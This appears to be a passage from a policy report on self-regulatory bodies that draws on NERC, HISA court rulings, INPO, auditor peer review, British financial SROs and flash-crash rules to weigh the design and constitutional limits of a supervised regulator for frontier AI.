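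NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024. It published a paper on the risks in July 2025. That September it issued an alert that required registered companies to assess how prepared they were. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider new rules for connecting large users to the grid. NERC's proposals in that proceeding became the basis for a FERC order.

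On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for "computational loads" by December 31. The term covers AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines and other large computing facilities. NERC also had to propose rules for registering these facilities, and to submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered.

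The draft standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. That was about four months after FERC's order. The deadline probably explains only part of this speed, because NERC had already been studying the problem for two years and had planned to move quickly.

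The legal step may matter more than the speed. NERC's standards have traditionally applied to companies that plan, own or operate parts of the grid, and National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time FERC has considered registering a class of electricity consumers. FERC left room for it in 2006, when it refused to define a "user" of the grid narrowly because it worried that doing so might exclude a large industrial customer whose demand could affect everyone else. Because Congress wrote section 215 broadly, FERC and NERC could start to regulate a new kind of company without a new law.

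### Whether the grid became more reliable

The kinds of failures that caused the 2003 blackout now do less damage. Trees still touch power lines, but in the 20 years after Congress passed the law, no such contact set off a cascading outage, in which one failure triggers others across the network. The worst outage involving trees, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and spread to only one neighboring system. Two other major blackouts, in Florida in 2008 and in the Southwest in 2011, began with human error. In both, as in 2003, operators did not know enough about the state of the grid.

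First and Faugust leave open whether the improvement came from the standards or from "sheer luck". Blackouts on the scale of 2003 were rare even under voluntary rules, so two decades without one is weaker evidence than it sounds. There is also no similar grid that kept voluntary rules to compare against. Utilities might have bought better monitoring equipment and trimmed more trees after 2003 even without a law, because the blackout had shown them what neglect could lead to.

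The evidence for the rule on trees is a little stronger than for the standards as a whole, because the rule targets a known cause of blackouts that has since done much less damage. A better test would compare how companies maintained their lines before and after the rule became mandatory, controlling for weather and spending. Counting violations would not be enough, since the number also depends on how hard NERC looks for them.

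The Texas outages show why counting only cascading failures would be misleading. Operators prevented a collapse of the grid, but people still died in the cold. Section 215 also limits what NERC and FERC can do about such emergencies, because neither may order companies to build more power plants or transmission lines. NERC can require a plant to protect its equipment against freezing, but it can't ensure that there are enough plants.

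## Horse racing and the constitutional limits on private regulators

The SEC, the CFTC and FERC control private regulators in different ways. The US Constitution sets a minimum for that control, and the clearest tests of that minimum come from horse racing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) writes and enforces national rules on doping and track safety for thoroughbreds, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Racing associations and several states have challenged almost every part of the arrangement in court.

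### A regulator modeled on FINRA

Each state used to regulate its own racing. After several well-publicized controversies, Congress replaced the state systems in 2020 with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which passed with bipartisan support, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Act recognized HISA, a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware shortly before. HISA's track safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its anti-doping program in May 2023.

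HISA drafts every rule, including those on investigations and penalties. The FTC publishes each proposal for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it, as Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan explains in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). The FTC must approve a rule consistent with the Act and with the rules it has already approved. Congress modeled the Act on the law that governs FINRA, but at first left out one important feature, the SEC's power to rewrite a private regulator's rules.

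Five of HISA's nine directors must come from outside the horse industry. The Act also bars from the board anyone who has a financial interest in covered horses or provides goods or services to them. FINRA, by contrast, reserves board seats for its industry. HISA's own nominating committee chooses the directors, and the FTC has no role in selecting them.

The racing industry funds HISA through fees, which a state can collect and pass on. If the state refuses, HISA charges people in the sport directly, and the state may no longer impose taxes or fees to finance its own racing program. HISA at first charged higher fees for races with more prize money. Churchill Downs, the company that stages the Kentucky Derby, sued after receiving a bill for roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court found the fee formula "arbitrary and capricious", and HISA has since switched to charging a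 fee for each horse that starts a race. An AI regulator whose members differ greatly in size could expect a similar lawsuit.

A separate private organization, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, enforces the doping rules on HISA's behalf. It tests horses without notice, investigates and brings charges. A trainer is responsible for any substance found in a horse's sample, even if he knew nothing about it. He can contest the charge before an arbitrator, then before an administrative law judge (an official who hears cases within a government agency), then before the FTC if it agrees to take the case, and finally in federal court. The penalty stays in force in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. By June 2026 HISA's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

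### Whether racing became safer

In 2024 HISA told the Supreme Court that track conditions were improving and the death rate among horses was falling, SCOTUSblog reported. HISA was then asking the Court to preserve its powers, and its anti-doping program was little more than a year old. Death rates may also have been falling before HISA existed.

Comparing tracks under HISA's rules with tracks outside them helps separate HISA's effect from changes across the whole sport, such as better veterinary care. But the tracks outside the rules are not a random sample. Texas has not joined, so its tracks cannot send their races to bettors in other states, while a court order prevents HISA from enforcing its rules in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. Tracks that can't earn money from bettors elsewhere may offer smaller prizes, attract less healthy horses and spend less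 on their surfaces. Any of these could raise the horses' death rate whether or not HISA's rules work.

Chance is also a problem, because deaths are rare. If horses make 5,000 starts at a track in a year and the underlying risk is 1.5 deaths per 1,000 starts, one would expect seven or eight deaths, but five or ten would not be surprising. A fair test would therefore pool several years and compare the change in the death rate after 2022 at tracks that HISA regulates with the change at tracks that stayed outside. Without such a test, HISA's claim is plausible but not established.

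### Two coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to exercise regulatory power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. The doctrine comes largely from two attempts by Congress to rescue the coal industry during the Depression. A 1935 law let the producers of most of the country's coal agree with representatives of most miners on wages and hours that would bind every other mine. The Supreme Court struck the law down in Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). The Court objected to regulation by "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business.

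Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them.

These cases left much unsettled. The coal producers made the final decision under the 1935 law and only proposed prices under the 1937 law, whereas a modern SRO often has a role between these two. FINRA, for example, needs the SEC's approval for most of its rules but not to charge or fine a broker. The coal cases concerned wages, hours and prices, so they offer little guidance on private bodies that investigate and prosecute.

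### The dispute over HISA's rules

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that HISA's rulemaking power failed the test. The FTC could check whether a rule was consistent with the Act, but it could not reject one on policy grounds. When people objected to HISA's rule on horseshoes, for instance, the FTC replied that it had no power to question HISA's view. The FTC could recommend a change, but HISA did not have to accept it.

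Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all accepted the amended system. HISA still drafts the rules and the FTC must still approve those consistent with the Act, but the FTC now has final authority over their content. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* describes the exchange between the courts and Congress as a "productive dialogue".

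The 2022 ruling probably doesn't threaten NERC, even though FERC can't rewrite NERC's standards. FERC can reject a standard on policy grounds or order a new one, and the FTC had neither power over HISA in 2022. The power to rewrite rules therefore doesn't seem to be the only way to satisfy the doctrine.

### The dispute over enforcement

HISA can issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something. The appeals courts disagree about whether the FTC controls these powers closely enough:

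| Appeals court | HISA's rulemaking since the amendment | HISA's enforcement | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Constitutional | Unconstitutional | June 2026 |
| Sixth Circuit | Constitutional | Constitutional | December 2025 |
| Eighth Circuit | Constitutional | Constitutional | 2024; the Supreme Court vacated it in 2025, and no new ruling had followed by July 2026 |

The Sixth Circuit upheld HISA's enforcement powers in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could use its new authority over the rules to control enforcement. For example, the FTC could write rules that bar overbroad subpoenas or give suspects a full hearing and a free lawyer. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2024, with one judge dissenting on this point. The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in July of that year, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold.

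In June 2025, in FCC v. Consumers' Research, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) use of a private company to help run a fund for telephone and internet service. The company produces the financial projections that the FCC uses to set telephone companies' contributions to the fund. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could review its work from scratch, while the company made no policy and had to follow the FCC's directions. Opponents said that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the projections. The Court answered that it was enough that the projections could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts.

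This standard is lower than one might expect, since a supervisor as short-staffed as the CFTC could meet it by signing whatever its SRO sent. It is harder to reconcile with a system like the NFA's, in which rules can take effect without the supervisor's signature.

Days after that decision, the Supreme Court vacated all three appeals courts' rulings on HISA and told them to reconsider. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again on December 17, 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that HISA "yields to FTC supervision and lacks the final say", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). He relied partly on the FTC's power to review penalties from scratch. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit again declared the enforcement powers unconstitutional.

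Duncan, who wrote for the Fifth Circuit, argues that a review of the penalty comes too late, because by then HISA's agents have searched the property, taken the records, brought the charge and imposed the fine. He cites a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. HISA's investigators found them two weeks after the ban began, and the veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month suspension. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal. In another case, the accused settled with HISA, so the FTC never reviewed the search or the penalty.

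The FTC also has no role when HISA asks a court for an injunction. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could write a rule requiring HISA to get its permission. Duncan replied that Congress gave HISA the power to sue and that an agency can't rewrite a statute. The Fifth Circuit's argument is stronger here than it is for fines, because the FTC can at least cancel a fine.

Duncan compares HISA to a group of car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers, while the police review the tickets later. In that case, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit. He distinguishes FINRA because the SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself, end FINRA's role as a regulator and remove its directors, while the FTC has no equivalent powers over horse racing or HISA. These are real differences, but the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the speed limit if the police also patrolled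 the road. The comparison therefore casts some doubt on FINRA too, and Duncan expressly leaves open whether FINRA is constitutional.

The Fifth Circuit has put its latest ruling on hold, so HISA continues to operate in most places where it did before. In May 2026, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (Drummond, West and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The federal government and HISA responded on August 28. The government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes HISA as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, which is close to the role that the Court approved in Sunshine Anthracite. The appeals courts disagree, so the Supreme Court is likely to take a case, though it does not have to.

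### Why Alpine's expulsion had to wait

FINRA accused the broker Alpine Securities of defying an earlier disciplinary order and tried to expel it through an expedited process. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC considered the merits. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC afterwards, but by then it might have lost its customers and staff, leaving little to gain from winning. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, because a private body would in practice have made the final decision to close a firm.

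The ruling was narrow. Alpine had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before it hears the full case, so the judges assessed who was likely to win without settling the question. They let FINRA continue its proceeding as long as no expulsion took effect before the SEC reviewed it. They did not decide whether FINRA may impose lesser penalties before SEC review, or whether its officials must be formally appointed as officers of the United States.

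An order that blocks the release of an AI model could be as serious as an expulsion. A developer with one leading model could lose much of its market if rivals released theirs during a delay of several months. A court that followed the Alpine decision might well require the supervisor to review such an order before it took effect. But if the model was already in use, waiting for review would leave a possibly dangerous product on the market. Congress could let the supervisor itself order a temporary halt. The Cato Institute suggests the statute should set fixed deadlines for review and specify whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal.

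### The president's control after Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, although the law allowed him to do so only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld such protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to dismiss subordinates who exercise his power for them to remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

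The law firm Mayer Brown concludes in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can now dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies too. The Court was more cautious about the Federal Reserve in a separate decision that day, ruling only that the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case before dismissing her, as Bomboy explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

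Slaughter gives the president more control over whoever supervises an AI SRO. It is less clear whether he could also dismiss the SRO's directors. That probably depends on whether the SRO counts as part of the government. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, a nominally private railroad, was part of the government because Congress had created it by a special law to serve public purposes and the government had kept the permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

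Duncan applied this test to HISA and found it private, because its founders created it under state law for the industry's purposes and its own committee picks the directors. If that is right, Slaughter does not apply directly to the directors. The result is rather odd, since the president can dismiss an FTC commissioner who reviews a racing penalty but not the directors of the private body that imposed it. A future challenger could argue that HISA's directors exercise the president's power as much as the commissioner does.

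The test also complicates the design of an AI regulator. Letting public officials appoint its board would strengthen the government's control, which counted in favor of the arrangement in Consumers' Research. But if Congress had also created the regulator, it would look much more like Amtrak. Its directors would then need to be appointed as the Constitution requires, and the president could probably dismiss them at will. Congress would reduce this risk by recognizing an existing non-profit that chose its own board, as Thomas proposes for the Frontier Model Forum.

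### The objection to a FINRA for AI

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that Congress cannot copy FINRA because FINRA is unconstitutional. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in Kielczewski v. SEC. He bases it on the Appointments Clause, which governs how the officers who help the president enforce federal law are appointed. The Senate must confirm senior officers, but Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law without any such appointment.

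This objection goes further than the one the Fifth Circuit accepted. Under the court's reasoning, closer supervision by the FTC might save HISA's enforcement powers, but for Morgan, supervision is not enough if the people who wield the power were not properly appointed.

Supporters of an AI SRO can point out that the Fifth Circuit, which has not been sympathetic to HISA, rejected a very similar argument. A racing company claimed that HISA's directors were officers of the United States. Duncan replied that the Appointments Clause covers people in the government, and that HISA is private under Lebron. He added that Congress could not use this distinction to hand all executive power to a company, because the private nondelegation doctrine forbids that.

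That reply is good but may not last. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the clause covers anyone with significant and continuing government authority, even a private employee. Duncan declined to follow that opinion because he thought Lebron bound him, but the Supreme Court could adopt its reading. In a brief published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, outside lawyers have already asked the Court to decide the appointments and nondelegation questions together in the racing cases.

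A better reply is to redesign the SRO so that it drafts standards, tests models and recommends penalties, while a properly appointed official makes every decision that binds a developer against its will. Even if Morgan were right about FINRA, it would be hard to argue that the SRO's staff were officers of the United States, because their advice would have no legal force. The Cato Institute would similarly leave research, testing and auditing to private bodies, but require a federal agency to make decisions on disclosure, sanctions and deployment, or to review them before they took effect.

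This design gives up some of what makes an SRO attractive. The supervisor would need enough experts to make decisions quickly, and it would have to pay them government salaries. Access to models could also raise legal problems. HISA's members must agree to searches to take part in racing, but the Fifth Circuit still treated those searches as a private body's use of government power. If a developer refused to give testers access to a model, it would therefore be safer for the supervisor to order that access itself.

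Even government agencies may lose some of their power to fine. On November 10, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a challenge from Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that the Labor Department had fined about half a million dollars over its treatment of migrant workers. The farm argued that only a federal court could impose such a penalty. The justices seemed divided, according to KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026), and the government's lawyer warned that a broad ruling would lead to massive underenforcement. If the farm wins on broad grounds, having the supervisor of an AI SRO impose its fines might not be enough, and the supervisor might have to sue for them in federal court.

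### What a statute would need

No design is certain to survive while the courts disagree about HISA. A cautious statute for a supervised AI regulator would include these features:

- The supervisor must approve every binding rule before it takes effect, with no approval by default. It can reject a rule on policy grounds and rewrite it.
- The supervisor can investigate developers itself, and it alone can issue subpoenas or sue.
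- Fines, expulsions and orders that block a model take effect only after the supervisor has reviewed the case from scratch, within a fixed deadline. In an emergency, the supervisor can order a temporary halt.
- The supervisor can remove the SRO's directors for misconduct and withdraw its recognition.
- Conflict-of-interest rules keep developers from deciding cases against their competitors.
- The supervisor's head is a properly appointed officer whom the president can dismiss, and developers can appeal to a federal court.
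- If the Supreme Court rules that agencies cannot impose fines themselves, the supervisor can ask a federal court to impose them.

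## Three comparisons: nuclear power, auditing and British finance

Three other industries help show how much each part of the supervised model contributes. American nuclear operators have a private body that has no legal power but has worked fairly well. American auditors had a voluntary system that failed. British investment firms had SROs with legal authority and a supervisor, but the government still abolished those SROs.

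### Nuclear power: a shared fate

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously. It now has 22 members, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. INPO wrote the report's chapter on its own work, so its claims of success call for some caution.

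INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member companies. It has no public governors, although a council of 10 to 15 outsiders advises it. INPO cannot make law, fine anyone or close a reactor. The NRC can do all three, and it inspects plants for compliance with federal rules. INPO judges plants against standards it writes with the industry, which often go beyond the federal rules. Its budget of about $110 million comes mainly from members' dues. About a third of its technical staff are engineers and managers on loan from members, usually for 18 to 24 months.

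INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. In a full review, 18 to 25 experts watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance, training and management, and compare what they see with the industry's standards. INPO scores each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting.

Other chief executives also learn the results at an annual conference, where they meet in closed session and see a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. Criticism from people who run the same kind of plant is harder for an executive to dismiss as bureaucratic than criticism from a government inspector.

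A poor evaluation can also raise what a member pays for insurance. Many members belong to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have instructed INPO to give it copies of their evaluation reports. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons the organization works.

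If a company still does not improve, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. The NRC does not supervise any of this, but it uses operating data that INPO collects, and its staff can observe some evaluations if the company agrees. If INPO discovers a violation of federal rules, it tells the company first and makes sure the NRC learns of the violation if the company does not report it.

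The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO can depend on the NRC to make companies act on INPO's criticism. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years, with little effect on its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president condemned the company's management in a letter to its leaders, and the company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards.

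People living near the plant could not have learned of INPO's criticism, because its reports are confidential. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust that nobody will use their words against them. That is plausible, and confidentiality is reasonable as long as a public regulator inspects the same plants, because otherwise nobody outside the industry would know that a plant was dangerous.

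In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to nuclear executives' belief that an accident at one plant would harm them all. Later figures are consistent with his view. At the end of 2024, the median plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents were close to record lows. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that its goal of halving consequential equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level is proving difficult.

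These figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, some weak plants closed, and plants earn more money when they run without interruption. INPO's work on particular faults is somewhat better evidence of its effect. For example, generator failures that cut power production or prolonged an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began visiting plants in 2004 to review their generators and suspended the visits once performance improved, though an unusual run of failures can also end by itself.

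Frontier AI developers are only partly hostages of each other. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, governments might well restrict every developer. Public hostility can also hurt all of them, as the opposition to data centers shows. A City Journal opinion piece in favor of self-regulation argues that this hostility gives AI companies an urgent reason to cooperate, but concedes that they are "wired for competition, not collaboration."

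Smaller failures would give AI developers conflicting interests. When utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity within their own territories, so they lost few customers by helping another company run its plant better. If an AI developer has to withdraw a model, its customers can switch to a rival. Engineers lent to inspect a rival developer would also see some of that rival's most valuable secrets. And AI developers do not have to pay for each other's accidents, though Congress could require this with a law like the Price-Anderson Act. Peer pressure alone would therefore probably work much less well on AI developers than on nuclear operators.

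Even in nuclear power, newcomers do not automatically take part in self-regulation. INPO's Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO had not communicated much with some designers of new reactors, many of which are working on very small ones. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered proposing a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the new body would add to strong federal regulation rather than replace it (Claims Journal, 2010).

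### Auditing: oversight without power

Companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts every year. In 1977, after the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad and revelations that American companies had bribed foreign officials, Congress considered regulating auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade association, offered a private system instead. Every three years, each participating firm would hire another firm to review its quality controls. A new Public Oversight Board, with members from outside the profession, would monitor the reviews.

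By 2002 about 1,300 firms belonged to the system, and they audited more than 99 percent of American companies registered with the SEC, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The board's last chairman, Charles Bowsher, told the Senate that the early reviews had brought real improvements. But he also recalled that in 1978 the accounting professor John Burton had predicted that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching."

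The review standards were so general that an expert panel thought firms with weak practices could still pass. The panel wanted reviewers to treat the Oversight Board as their main client so that they would put the public first, but the institute refused. Reviewers also skipped any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit or an investigation, and these included some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

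Discipline was weaker still. The institute's ethics division could not compel testimony or talk to the company whose audit was in question, and it had no legal power to keep its files confidential during a lawsuit. It usually waited two or three years for the lawsuit to end, out of fairness to the accused, and its own investigation then took about another 18 months. Its harshest penalty was expulsion from the institute, because only the states could revoke an accountant's license.

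The Oversight Board had no authority over these disciplinary cases, and it depended on the accounting firms for funding. According to Bowsher, the firms' section of the institute had once cut off the board's funding to restrict its work. The formal charter the board received in 2001 capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. The institute and at least one of the five largest firms proposed the cap, and the SEC's chairman accepted it to get the firms to agree to the charter. The cap was more than 50 percent above the board's regular spending, so it may have had little effect in an ordinary year, but it would have mattered if the board had wanted to start a large investigation that the firms opposed.

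Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Deloitte was reviewing the quality controls of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and extended the review to Andersen's Houston office because of Enron. It found fault with some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, but still passed the firm, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. If Deloitte followed the usual practice, it did not examine the Enron audit itself.

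Mistakes like Andersen's good result were probably not rare. CNN Money (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that SEC staff had found what they considered major mistakes in peer reviews of the five largest firms, and that the final assessments often did not reflect them.

On January 17, 2002, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new private regulator, worked out with the institute and the five largest firms. He had not consulted the Oversight Board, which decided three days later to dissolve itself. In a letter to Pitt, Bowsher (2002) wrote that the board could not oversee the profession effectively and that it would "mislead the public to seem to do so." Bowsher asked Congress to create a statutory SRO with leaders fully independent of the accounting firms. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board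 (PCAOB) under the SEC.

| | Before 2002 | Under the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects audit firms | Another audit firm, which the firm hires | The PCAOB's own staff |
| Who pays for oversight | Audit firms | Mainly the companies whose shares the public can buy |
| Evidence | Investigators rely on cooperation | The PCAOB can demand documents and testimony from audit firms |
| Harshest penalty | Loss of membership in a private association | Fines, and a ban on auditing listed companies |

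Auditors had some of the same reasons as nuclear operators to police each other. A scandal at one firm could damage trust in all of them, and the Enron scandal led to regulation of the whole profession. But when Andersen collapsed, its clients moved to the remaining large firms, so its rivals gained as well as lost. The large firms also reviewed each other, which gave them a reason to be lenient. AI developers would be in a similar position if they had to evaluate each other's models. Lawsuits would be a problem for them too, because a developer facing a claim for damages would hesitate to give a private body records that the other side might obtain.

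The PCAOB is much more independent of the firms it oversees, but it has become more exposed to politics. The SEC appoints its members and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, can dismiss them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate. That July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new leadership. A board that chose its own members would have been less vulnerable to a change of government, but it might have been less independent of the profession.

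### British finance: divided responsibility

Britain's system looked more like a supervised SRO. Under the Financial Services Act 1986, investment firms needed authorization, and most obtained it by joining one of several SROs supervised by the Securities and Investments Board (SIB). Some people had wanted a powerful public agency like the SEC, but the SIB was a private company funded by fees from investment firms, as the Bank of England's *City regulation after Big Bang* explains. Its powers came from statute. In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine would probably rule out a private supervisor.

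The first major scandal was the theft of hundreds of millions of pounds from the pension funds of companies controlled by Robert Maxwell, a newspaper owner who died in November 1991. Part of the scheme relied on stock lending, in which a fund lends its shares for a fee. Maxwell used the pension funds' shares as security for loans to his own businesses.

One SRO, the Investment Management Regulatory Organisation (IMRO), was responsible for the firms that managed the pension money. The Independent's *View from City Road* reported that IMRO had admitted its failings. The column argued that IMRO should have asked more questions about the stock lending, but also that it had become a scapegoat. Another SRO, the Securities and Futures Authority, regulated some of the firms that did business with Maxwell, so responsibility for watching his dealings was divided between the two.

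The second scandal affected far more people. From 1988, salesmen persuaded employees to leave or not to join their employers' pension schemes, and to buy personal pensions that were often worse. In May 1997 the chancellor of the exchequer, Gordon Brown, told Parliament that firms had mis-sold pensions to 600,000 people, of whom only 7,000, just over 1 percent, had received compensation (Hansard 1997). The Independent reported the same month that the SIB had criticized Prudential, the country's largest insurer, over claims of mis-selling and an alleged refusal to compensate victims.

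The SROs had legal authority over these firms, so a lack of formal power cannot explain the delay. Working out who had lost money, and how much, was a huge task for any regulator. But the compensation rate was still about 1 percent several years after the problem became known, which suggests that the SROs did not press their members very hard.

Brown announced the end of the system on May 20, 1997, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election. He complained that dividing the work between the SIB and the SROs was inefficient, confused investors and made it unclear who was responsible for what. Banks, brokers and insurers were also merging into groups that did all three kinds of business. A single bank could have five regulators, and Brown claimed that firms' compliance departments had grown almost larger than their marketing departments. He wanted one regulator, with powers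 set by statute, that would "put the public interest first." It would still consult the industry and treat professional investors differently from the general public.

The scandals were therefore not the only reason for the change. Ministers played them down and emphasized efficiency and cost, although Brown did say he wanted to make another case of pension mis-selling less likely. He also took banking supervision away from the Bank of England, a public institution, after the banks BCCI and Barings collapsed. The government objected to fragmented regulation as much as to self-regulation. The United States dealt with milder fragmentation through the merger that created FINRA, which survived its own scandals.

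Critics disagreed about what was wrong with Brown's plan. Kenneth Clarke, his Conservative predecessor, complained that Brown had thrown the regulatory system into turmoil without giving details, and noted that banking, insurance and investment had until then had separate regulators with different skills. Michael Taylor, a professor of financial regulation, thought the plan changed too little. In Accountancy Age's *Judgement day* (1997), he joked that its designers had taken a standard SRO and "fed it on steroids." The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Does Britain need a financial regulator*, written from a free-market point of view, objects that the old system had never been self-regulation, because its bodies were monopolies ultimately responsible to the Treasury. That seems too strong, given how much influence members had over the rules, but firms did have little choice about joining.

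In October 1997 the SIB changed its name to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), as HM Treasury's *New Financial Regulator to be called Financial Services Authority* (1997) announced. At first the FSA had to rely on the old SROs' powers, according to The Independent's *The Queen's Speech*. Parliament gave it powers of its own in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The industry continued to pay for regulation through fees, but it no longer had its own SROs.

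The FSA did not last either. It supervised Northern Rock, whose customers queued to withdraw their savings in 2007, and other banks that the government had to rescue in 2008. In a statement on financial reform, printed in MPA's *Council for Financial Stability to be introduced*, the government conceded that regulators as well as banks had to learn from the crisis. The Bank of England and a new Financial Conduct Authority replaced the FSA in April 2013. The Bank regained responsibility for the soundness of banks, and the Authority took over consumer protection. The FSA's failure shows that a single statutory regulator can also miss enormous risks, but it does not vindicate the SROs, which had never supervised banks.

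## How fast supervised bodies have responded to new technology

Supporters of SROs often claim that SROs keep up with new technology better than agencies do. Selig, for example, argues that modern markets move too fast for agencies to oversee alone. One can test the general claim by counting the days between the event that exposed a problem and the binding rule that dealt with it. The number varies greatly, even among the responses to a single stock market crash.

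### The flash crash and the trading pause

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell more than 600 points in about five minutes before recovering, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) recounts. Exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall, but the flash crash did not trigger them.

SEC chairman Mary Schapiro called the heads of the exchanges and FINRA to a meeting. The exchanges and FINRA then proposed rules under which every American exchange would pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. The SEC invited public comment and approved the rules on June 10, 35 days after the crash, according to the SEC (2010). It expected the exchanges to start using them as early as the next day.

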